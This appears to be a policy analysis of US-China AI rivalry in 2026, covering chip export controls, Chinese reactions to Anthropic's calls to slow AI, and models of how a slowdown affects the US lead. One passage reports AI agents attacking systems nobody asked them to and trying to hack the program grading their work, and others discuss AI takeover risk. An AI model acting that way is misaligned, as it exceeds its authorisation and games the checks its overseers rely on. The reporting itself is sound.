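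BIS's (2026) November rule on remote access gave Beijing another reason for caution. Exporters now need a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule did not cancel the H200 licences, but it threatened the rented compute that Chinese companies had used instead of imported chips. As long as they could rent better chips in Malaysia, Beijing's refusal of the H200 hurt them less than it appeared to.

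### Back doors and bargaining

The security complaint is harder to judge. Some ministries probably do fear back doors. Members of Congress had proposed location tracking, and any government would worry about running sensitive systems on a rival's hardware. The January 2026 requirement to send each chip through an American laboratory probably added to the worry. But this fear does not explain the quotas. If back doors were Beijing's main concern, it would probably have banned the chips from government networks, power companies and the army, and left commercial services such as video apps alone. Instead it rationed purchases by commercial companies that already ran large numbers of Nvidia chips, and then let ByteDance and Tencent have 20,000 more.

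Perhaps Beijing was holding out for something better. Four months after it turned down the H20, Washington offered the H200, which is almost seven times as powerful, so waiting seemed to work. Trump had also said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip. But Nvidia was lobbying hard for H200 sales, and Washington might have approved them anyway. No Chinese official is on record as demanding Blackwell chips in return for buying H200s, and Washington had not improved its offer when Beijing loosened its restrictions in July. Asked about that decision, the Chinese embassy in Washington said only that China opposed the "weaponisation of technological and economic issues", The Straits Times reported. Beijing may have preferred its policy for other reasons and welcomed the bargaining power as a side effect.

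### The state and its companies

Chinese companies asked for more than 400,000 of the chips, so it is misleading to say that "China" did not want them. A shortage of compute immediately hurts a company that trains models, because its products are delayed and it loses customers. The same company gains little from a stronger Huawei ten years from now. It may even be worse off, because Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing. None of them would like buying essential equipment from a competitor, and some are designing their own chips.

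The companies don't want to depend entirely on Nvidia either, because the American rules change so often. Most would presumably choose a mixture, with Nvidia chips for the hardest training and Chinese ones for the rest. The government's quotas also produce a mixture, but with far fewer Nvidia chips than the companies would choose. This conflict explains how Liang Wenfeng can complain about a lack of compute while Beijing seems in no hurry to relieve it. It also means that pressure from Chinese developers is a poor guide to what their government would give up in a negotiation.

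### What refusing a sale says about an offer

Washington asked for money in return for these chips, not limits on Chinese AI. A Chinese official could therefore turn down the H200 without taking a position on whether AI should develop more slowly, and without refusing anything Americans had presented as a step towards safety. The episode is evidence of how much Beijing values relief from the controls, which matters for proposals to trade the controls for AI limits, but it did not test such a proposal.

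Beijing valued the relief on offer less than many Americans assumed. Both sides of the debate in Washington treated the H200 as highly valuable to China. FDD feared what China would do with it, and the administration charged 25% of the price for access. But Beijing took perhaps 90,000 chips in a quarter and told companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland. One reason is that finished chips compete with the industry Beijing is trying to build. Chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory would help that industry, so Beijing might value them more, but Washington has not offered to release them.

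The other reason is that Washington could withdraw the relief at any time. A clause in a negotiated agreement would be somewhat harder to cancel than an export licence, but we can't tell from the H200 sales how much more Beijing would concede for that security. Suspicion of American motives did not lead Beijing to refuse the chips outright. Chinese officials had heard Lutnick say that the sales were meant to create dependence, but they still bought some of the chips when their own developers ran short, and they set the quantity and conditions themselves.

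## How did China respond to the 2026 American calls to slow AI?

On September 13, 2026, the *Global Times* accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of wanting to choke China's AI industry first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards. In an essay a day earlier, Amodei had called for slower AI development and strict limits on the chips China can buy. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied mildly and did not mention chips. Several Chinese researchers and programmers were as suspicious of Anthropic as the *Global Times* was, though they objected more to its commercial motives and power than to the export controls.

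These reactions are better evidence for the lock-in reading than the ministries' statements about chips, because this time people in China were responding to a proposal to slow down. But nearly all of them concern one company, Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026).

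### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic argued for a larger American lead before it argued for a slowdown. On May 14 it published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation by Chinese companies, so the United States has kept its advantage in compute and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Washington has done nothing and Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic wrote that the United States would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety in the first scenario. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, pointed out that Amodei had presented a version of these scenarios in January 2025. It also questioned the assumption that a couple of years would decide the competition.

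Three weeks later, on June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people directing each step. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. The labs would also need a way to verify that the others had stopped. This proposal is much closer to a mutual slowdown than the May paper was, since Chinese and American companies would accept the same terms.

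On September 12, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase "pacing the frontier" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, linking to an open letter from that summer with the same name. He gave two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted to give companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training.

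Amodei asked each American frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators, such as those at the non-profit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic promised to give this access immediately, whatever its competitors did. Amodei also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

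Amodei wanted tighter controls from Washington. He asked the government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, distillation, and the theft of model weights. Some of this was already policy, but Washington was licensing sales of the H200 at the time, so he was asking for stricter rules than those in force. Nine weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access.

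The last step on Amodei's list is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but in outlining this step he proposed no limit for China to accept and offered it no concession on chips.

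Amodei's three numbered steps were evaluators, coordination among democracies and coordination with the world, though he added that they need not happen strictly in that order. The chip demands are not one of these steps, but *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that the export controls were meant to give democracies time to slow down. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed by more. In the US government's tests, the best Chinese models covered were about six to eight months behind. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, so either the lead had to grow or China had to slow down as well. He expected his measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

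Chinese readers could see that Amodei wanted to stay ahead and could disagree only about his reasons. He presented the lead as a way to make AI safer and prevent Chinese military dominance, but his critics in China thought he was using the safety argument to justify the lead.

### What the ministries said, and about what

News outlets disagree about whether the Chinese commerce ministry condemned the essay. Stan wrongly reported that the ministry had called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry made that remark on September 9, three days before the essay appeared.

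The full Chinese text is in CCTV News' *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026) ("Commerce Ministry responds to so-called US accusations of AI distillation"). A reporter had asked about an advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency that accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The ministry called the American announcement further clear proof of technological hegemony and of an attempt to monopolise computing power. Two English reports from the time, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) and Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), also link the ministry's statement to the advisory. The mistake probably came from a *Global Times* article about Amodei. ChinaTechNews' summary of that article, *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China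 AI Stance* (2026), describes the statement as a reply to the distillation claims.

In its statement, the ministry accused American security agencies of tying the interests of individual companies to national security. It also complained that some American AI companies shut out whole regions in their user agreements. The ministry named no company, but the description fits Anthropic, which does not offer its models in China. The Chinese government was thus already describing American AI companies and security services as partners in suppressing competition before Amodei published anything about pacing. But the ministry also said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional" talks on AI with the United States, as the two presidents had agreed.

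Asked about the essay on September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served no one's interest, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A fuller version of his answer in the *Global Times* adds that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI. Guo criticised the essay's alarm and its hostility to China, but he did not use the word hegemony or mention chips. He neither accepted nor rejected the idea that both countries might slow down.

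The Chinese spokesperson had little reason to reject the proposal. President Trump had already dismissed the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later, with AI on the agenda. Attacking the proposal would have meant quarrelling with a private citizen over a policy that Trump did not support, just before a summit that both governments wanted to go well.

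### The case in the *Global Times*

The *Global Times* was under less diplomatic restraint in its September 13 commentary, which appears in full in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). The writer begins by sarcastically comparing Amodei's proposal to a campaign against *neijuan*, the Chinese word for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. The writer then argues that the appeal hides a plan to apply *kabozi* (a "chokehold") to China, widen the gap, and only then seek conditional talks on slowing down together. As evidence, the writer cites three of Amodei's demands: no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment for China, action against distillation, and protection of model weights from theft.

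The writer accepts that AI could escape control and calls this a problem for all humanity, but objects that a slowdown without China makes no sense because China is too large a supplier of AI to leave out. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports the Global Times as saying that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control. Amodei also thinks that a worldwide slowdown needs China.

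The commentary describes the content of Amodei's plan fairly, but its order less fairly. Amodei asked Washington to widen the American lead and put coordination with China last, but he also wrote that the steps could overlap, which the commentary leaves out. "First choke, then negotiate" better fits Anthropic's May paper, which said outright that talks with China would be most likely to succeed if America had kept its advantage. The commentary also omits the outside evaluators, the only part of the plan that Anthropic had promised to carry out alone. Its charge that Amodei wants to exclude China from global AI governance is hard to reconcile with its own statement that he wants to negotiate with China.

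Global Times followed with a longer report on September 14, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The newspaper counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and interviewed three experts, who made rather different arguments.

Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, came closest to the lock-in reading. He called the proposals "hostile" and "groundless", and said that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and enlarge the American lead. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can negotiate with a rival while restricting it, as Washington and Beijing had done for years. But Xiang's complaint raises a practical problem, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put more precisely to the Associated Press.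 She asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with the safety of frontier models while it restricts China's access to the chips needed to build them.

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, emphasised Anthropic's commercial interests. In her account, Amodei wants more restrictions to protect his company's position against Chinese open-weight models, which compete with its closed ones on price, performance and popularity with programmers. She too describes an attempt to preserve a lead, but the lead is Anthropic's, and American competitors could make the same complaint.

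Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and used to work with Amodei, thought the company benefited from fear. If governments believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, he said, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for new companies to enter the market. He also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

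The paper relied heavily on American sources to support these suspicions. It quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was making a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. It also quoted *The Atlantic*'s description of sceptics who saw the essay as a marketing pitch. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that Americans didn't believe Amodei either.

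By September 16, the accusation had expanded to nearly everyone in the American debate. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), also in the *Global Times*, discussed the executives who wanted to slow down alongside two politicians who worried about losing to China, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Johnson had ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its competitive edge. According to the experts in the article, both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American hegemony.

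Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, gave the article's clearest explanation of why a leading company would want a slowdown. He argued that American companies had watched Chinese models improve quickly and were finding it harder to stay ahead, so they wanted everyone else to slow down. This argument would apply to any call for restraint from a company that is losing its lead, with or without Amodei's chip demands. The article supports it with Stanford's estimate of a 2.7 percent capability gap.

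Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to stop while it continued. This fear of cheating differs from the fear that an honest slowdown would keep China in second place. Inspections could help with cheating, but they would not change China's starting position. The evaluators in Amodei's plan are meant to help with cheating, although a Chinese company might not trust an American evaluator such as METR.

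The report of September 16 is weaker evidence than it may seem. If both racing and slowing down count as containing China, the accusation is little help in predicting how Beijing would answer a particular offer. Another of the experts, Zhou Mi of a research academy for international trade, suggested a reason for such a general suspicion. He thought that Americans expect any country that gets ahead to push the others down, because Americans would do the same.

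### Resentment among Chinese technologists

The harshest attack came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, in a personal blog post on September 13, after the company released a new model. He compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang's 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates parts of the post and describes its reception.

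Liu imagines two futures. In one, AI greatly raises everyone's standard of living. In the other, which he names after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies own most of the resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second, and he says he stays at DeepSeek because it gives powerful models away. Liu does not mention chips or export controls in the passages that Zhang translates. He objects to a small group of companies having the best AI, and he would still object if Washington sold China every chip it wanted.

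Liu isn't enthusiastic about the race either. He writes kernels, the small programs that make a chip perform a calculation as fast as possible, and he expects AI to roughly match him at this within six months to a year. He says he has "no choice" but to join the arms race, because other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed his own work. Amodei also dislikes the speed of the race, but neither man trusts the other's side to stop, and Amodei says democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

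Readers on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, which many Chinese technologists use, overwhelmingly supported Liu. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's warnings as stale alarmism. Several prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned *Yicai*, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek did not endorse the post, but it was still online five days later.

Zhang thinks that political analysts and technologists in China misread Americans in different ways. Analysts in Beijing look for explanations in balance sheets and opinion polls and, after decades of suspicion going back to Mao, expect a coordinated plot. They tend to miss how sincerely people like Amodei believe what they write. Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI that Amodei believes democracy is better and AI brings power, so democracies must keep AI from their rivals. The acquaintance could hardly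 believe that Amodei's worldview was so simple. Technologists used to think that they and their American colleagues shared hopes and a practical attitude to business. They are now angry to find that some of those colleagues think they are fighting a new Cold War.

Her article is based on conversations and online comments, not a representative survey, and people who comment on a DeepSeek researcher's blog probably admire DeepSeek already. But the anger she describes comes from the group one would expect to be most receptive to American warnings, since its members read the same research and know some of the same people.

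### Did the chip demands cause the hostility?

If the chip demands were the main problem, proposals without them should have had a better reception. The table compares three.

| Proposal | Chip demand | Who responded in China | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None | Individual scientists | Signed it |
| Anthropic's verified pause, June 2026 | None in Fudan's account | Researchers at Fudan University | Doubted that it was workable or sincere |
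| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | No advanced chips or chipmaking tools for China | *Global Times* and its experts | Called it containment or commercial self-interest |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The same | Foreign Ministry | Warned against fearmongering and confrontation |

The October 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement asks the same of every country. Its Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who had also signed the 2024 article in *Science*. Some eminent Chinese scientists will evidently support an American proposal to strictly limit AI.

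This is hard to compare directly with September, though. A list of signatures leaves out people who disliked the statement. Yao and his colleagues signed as individuals and did not commit any company or ministry to anything. The statement also came from a non-profit, while Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's main competitors and had called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" to the world. Any of these differences could explain the warmer response.

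Anthropic's June proposal for a pause is a better test of whether chip controls affect how China reads American offers of restraint, because the same company had asked Washington to tighten controls on chips for China only three weeks earlier. Five Fudan University researchers assessed the proposal in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) and were unimpressed, but they did not mention the chip controls.

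Much of their case is about verification and would apply to an offer from anyone. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model out of sight in a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Models also change within weeks or months, so several generations could pass while diplomats negotiated. A pause also could not cover the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source projects beyond the leading companies.

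The rest of their case is about Anthropic. On June 1, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. It proposed the pause on June 4 and released two new models on June 9. To show the danger, Anthropic reported that its own model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software by May. The researchers noted that such data also advertised its technical lead. They also cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations, which made the company an unconvincing sponsor of a global pause.

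The Fudan article also found it suspicious that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In September, he wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so a pause then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His explanation is reasonable, but it came after the article.

The Fudan researchers come close to the lock-in reading once, though the beneficiary they name is again Anthropic. They report that a pause would raise the barriers for new companies and extend Anthropic's advantage, and they quote an American analyst who wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the competition in place. When they discuss rivalry between countries, they argue that no state will willingly restrict its own capabilities. They warn that a pause proposal could become a rhetorical weapon, but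 they do not accuse Washington of having written one for that purpose.

Suspicion of Anthropic therefore did not depend on the chip demands, but the demands seem to have changed the accusation from one about a company protecting its market to one about a country suppressing a rival. In September, the *Global Times* commentary and Xiang Ligang both based the charge of containment on the restrictions Amodei had asked for. Xiao Qian, Liu Shaoshan and Liu Shengyu focused on Anthropic's interests or power, as the Fudan researchers had in June. If Amodei had not asked for chip restrictions, the *Global Times* commentary would have lost its best evidence, but most of these critics could still have made their main argument.

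Even this comparison is imperfect, because a university research office writes more calmly than the *Global Times* on any subject. Relations had also worsened between June and September. The distillation advisory came out four days before the essay, and China had threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. By mid-September the Foreign Ministry had accused Anthropic of smearing China in a report about activities allegedly linked to the country. When Amodei repeated the distillation charge, he entered a dispute between governments that was less than a week old. That dispute may explain the speed and bitterness of the response at least as well as the chip demands do, since Anthropic had long made those demands.

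The coming summit probably had the opposite effect, since it gave the Foreign Ministry a reason to be polite. The new AI dialogue began in New York within a week of Guo's remarks. If Beijing had regarded every American warning about AI as a trap, it could have used the essay as an excuse to delay the dialogue.

### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) summarised his third step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The *Global Times* was therefore wrong that the talks would have to wait until America had a larger lead, but it was right in its main complaint, because the controls would stay in place during the talks. Amodei also praised the new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents.

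He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This was a small counterexample to Ma Jihua's claim in September that no company would really slow down. But the delay was short and voluntary, and Anthropic could end it at any time, so it would not have reassured anyone who feared cheating under a longer agreement.

In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support a pause if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He may think this condition is very unlikely to be met, but his statement is still closer to a conditional offer than anything in the September essay, because he named something China could agree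 to do. He has not suggested that Washington would relax the chip controls in return.

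## Would a mutual slowdown in fact preserve the American lead?

On September 16, 2026, two writers drew opposite conclusions from Amodei's call to slow AI. In the *Global Times*, Qi described his essay as "geared toward safeguarding the US lead in AI". Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Beijing would benefit. Whether a slowdown would preserve the American lead depends mostly on its form, not on what Amodei wanted. A slowdown proposed in good faith could still leave China in second place, and one meant to keep China down could help it catch up.

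### Five ways to slow down

The differences are clear in a simple model that measures AI ability in months of progress at normal speed, so a country developing AI normally gains one unit a month. In this model, China starts 8 units behind, which is at the upper end of the US government's 2026 estimates, and both countries normally move at the same speed. The numbers are only illustrative, since real progress is much less regular.

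| What happens | US speed | Chinese speed | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halve their speed | ½ | ½ | Stays at 8, but China needs 16 months to cover it |
| Both stop at once | 0 | 0 | Stays at 8 |
| Both accept the current US level as a ceiling | 0 | 1 | Closes in 8 months |
| Only the US halves its speed | ½ | 1 | Closes in 16 months |
| US controls halve China's speed for a year, then both stop | 1, then 0 | ½, then 0 | Grows to 14 and stays there |

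If only the US slows down, it gains half a unit a month while China gains one, so China closes the 8-unit American lead in 16 months. If a year of controls comes before a stop, the US gains 12 units during that year and China gains 6, so the lead grows from 8 units to 14.

An immediate stop by both countries would preserve the American lead, as the lock-in reading claims. A year of tighter chip controls followed by a stop would nearly double the lead, an effect the lock-in reading understates. The *Global Times* accused Amodei of planning roughly this sequence, and Amodei does want the controls to stay in place during any talks. But the lock-in reading is wrong about a ceiling at the current American level, because China could keep advancing until it caught up, and it is also wrong about a slowdown by the US alone.

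The effect of halving both countries' speed depends on how the lead is measured. The gap in test scores would stay the same, but China's delay would double from 8 months to 16. An agreement that slows both countries equally can therefore favour the United States if a new model brings a real advantage, for example in hacking, because the United States would have that advantage to itself for longer.

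But the gap would also stay at 8 without an agreement, because both countries normally advance at the same speed in the model. If China instead advances at 1.25 units a month to America's 1, it would close the gap in 32 months, and halving both speeds would double that to 64. If China advances at only 0.75, the gap would grow from 8 to 11 in a year, and halving both speeds would limit it to 9.5. Stopping both countries would hold the gap at 8, which would help whichever one expects to lose ground.

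The lock-in reading therefore assumes that China would otherwise catch up, but not everyone at DeepSeek seems sure it would. In October 2026 the company's researchers estimated that the gap could widen from between three and six months to nine months if they lost all access to distillation, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, which relays reporting by The Information. If they are right about the gap and lose that access, China would be better off with an immediate freeze than with continued competition.

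### If Chinese progress depends on American models

The model also assumes that neither country's speed affects the other's. In practice, Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use methods that American researchers discovered, so they have less to copy when American models improve more slowly.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the US halted. If the lead is 8 months, that means China would progress at two-thirds of its normal speed, so a ceiling at the current American level would bring parity in about a year instead of 8 months.

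The effect on a one-sided slowdown is larger. Suppose that China loses a third of its speed when the US stops and half as much when the US merely halves its own. China would then move at five-sixths of normal speed and gain on the US by

5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3

of a unit a month. It would need 24 months to close the gap, instead of 16. The United States would still lose its lead in the end, but it could slow down for much longer first.

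The essay *America First* suggests that the United States might be able to slow down without losing any of its lead. If Chinese companies mostly follow public American models, coordination among American companies might slow the whole frontier without a treaty. The companies could also release new abilities more slowly while their internal work continued at nearly full speed. The author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones. If the idea is right, it gives Beijing a reason for suspicion, because without inspectors inside the companies, it could not tell whether American laboratories had slowed their internal work or only their releases.

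According to Parekh, American companies now make distillation harder, partly by giving weaker answers to accounts they suspect of it. To the extent this works, it widens the American lead. But it also makes Chinese progress less dependent on American progress, so a later American slowdown would hold China back less.

AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to stop a foreign government's spies from stealing their models, so if the companies raced to build AI that outperforms people, China might have the same AI soon afterwards. The group argues that slowing down while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it reaches that level of AI.

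This helps Americans argue for a slowdown at home but makes it harder to persuade China. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Advocates of a slowdown have good reason to say this in Washington, where the usual objection is that China would win. But Chinese officials can read the same essays, and an assurance that America will stay ahead is also evidence that the offer is meant to lock in its lead.

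### Equal models, unequal numbers of chips

Even if Chinese models became just as good, the United States could run far more of them. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the real American advantage is a lead of about nine to one in compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack thinks AI systems will increasingly do the work of people, so nine times the chips would mean roughly nine times as many AI workers in offices, laboratories and, if necessary, the armed forces.

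The American advantage in compute for running models could grow if both countries used the same amount of compute for research. Suppose the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China puts half of its compute into research and the US matches that amount, the US has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

Compute also speeds up research, though less than proportionally, because researchers learn less from ten experiments run at once than from ten run in sequence. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American company could therefore give up part of its lead for safety and still be able to regain it. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in a single project while American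 companies kept theirs divided, in which case the national ratio would overstate any one American company's advantage.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of progress. This fits the trend in compute used for notable models, which grows four- to fivefold each year and so takes about a year and a half to grow tenfold. The compute lead therefore amounts to considerably more time than the 8 months in the model.

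A ceiling on models would close the capability gap, which refutes the claim that a slowdown would lock in the American lead in models. But the United States would keep its extra chips, and so its advantage in running models. Negotiators who wanted full parity would have to address compute too.

A limit on compute could be a percentage or a fixed cap, and both sound fair, but they would affect the American lead differently. AI Futures Project suggests requiring American developers to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. It thinks an international version could be broadly similar. If the US had nine units of compute and China had one, the 5 percent rule would leave the US 0.45 units for capability research and China 0.05, so the ratio would still be nine to one. If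 both instead accepted a cap of 0.05 units, their research budgets would be equal and the US would lose its advantage in research.

The United States could also pull away quickly when an agreement ends. Both countries would come out of a long pause with large numbers of chips that they had not been using to develop AI, and the United States would have nine times as many. AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder". Its scenario for an international deal, *AI 2040*, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that both countries would stand to lose their chips if the deal broke down. It also proposes making all AI research public so that each country could check on the other. That would shrink the American lead by giving Chinese developers American methods, but it would not reduce the lead in chips.

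### How long would nine to one last?

Chinese chip production and American policy could both change the ratio. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. It makes this comparison under two policies, each with both strong and weak growth in Chinese chip production.

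| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that let Chinese companies rent compute from US providers | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Under strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 could range from 5 to 17, depending on how strong China's own chip production is. If that production is strong, the advantage would be no larger than under the lenient policy with weak Chinese production. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely stay somewhere between the two policies, without a clear plan.

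American supporters of the controls expect Chinese chip production to stay weak. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's output will fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027. In June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China's best AI chips were falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. Beijing, by limiting chip imports, is betting that Chinese production will grow strong.

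*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports a Chinese estimate that the country's chipmakers need ten years to catch up. If that estimate is right, a long slowdown would work in China's favour. At half speed, AI would make only five years' worth of progress in that decade. China would then have its own chips at an earlier stage of AI development, when the United States was less likely to have made its lead permanent. China would gain this advantage only if the agreement slowed down models but not chip factories, and if those factories could obtain the machines and memory they need.

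A short freeze in 2027 would have a very different effect, because the American advantage in compute would be large and Chinese factories would have little time to respond. The length of a proposed freeze can therefore matter as much as its stated limit. An American who wanted to lock in a lead would prefer a short agreement when that lead was largest, while a Chinese official who trusted Huawei should want a long one.

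### The lead as room for caution

Many Americans who want to slow AI think the United States needs a lead to do so. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" to object that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down with safety laws. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country that is well ahead can delay without losing its lead.

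This argument is serious, and it doesn't require hostility to China. AI Futures Project, which would prefer an international agreement, also values the lead because the US could use it to slow down for a while, then speed up again if China was about to overtake it. In the group's illustrative example, racing carries a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control from humans, and slowing down as far as the lead allows reduces that chance to about 40 percent. The figures are hypothetical, but for anyone who believes something like them, a lead of a few months is extremely valuable.

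But the United States can gain safety from its lead only by slowing down and letting the lead shrink. In the model, halving American speed for 16 months eliminates the entire 8-unit lead. If Washington used the lead as time for caution, China would catch up, and the lock-in reading would be wrong about the result.

A US slowdown could preserve the American lead if Washington slowed China at the same time. Rhodium Group describes this as the logic of those who favour both speed limits and the strictest controls. If controls halve China's speed and the US halves its own, the gap stays at 8 for as long as the controls work. The arithmetic is the same as in a mutual slowdown, but China has not agreed to it and has no say in when it ends. Chinese officials who object to such a plan understand it correctly, even if its proponents care only about safety.

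### The same lead seen from Beijing

Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One country takes a step to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both can end up in more danger, even if neither wants a conflict. The United States may build a lead so that it can be careful, but Beijing has to consider what else a future American government might do with that lead.

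*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why AI could make the dilemma worse. AI ability is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, a modest lead might become decisive before the other side can respond. States have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain such an advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict between China and the United States.

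Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before that lead became durable.

War still seems an unlikely response to a lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that both countries have nuclear weapons, that sabotage might not work, and that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find that China does not yet appear determined to race towards it. That is a reason not to build a larger lead first, because China might start racing if it saw the United States trying to get far ahead.

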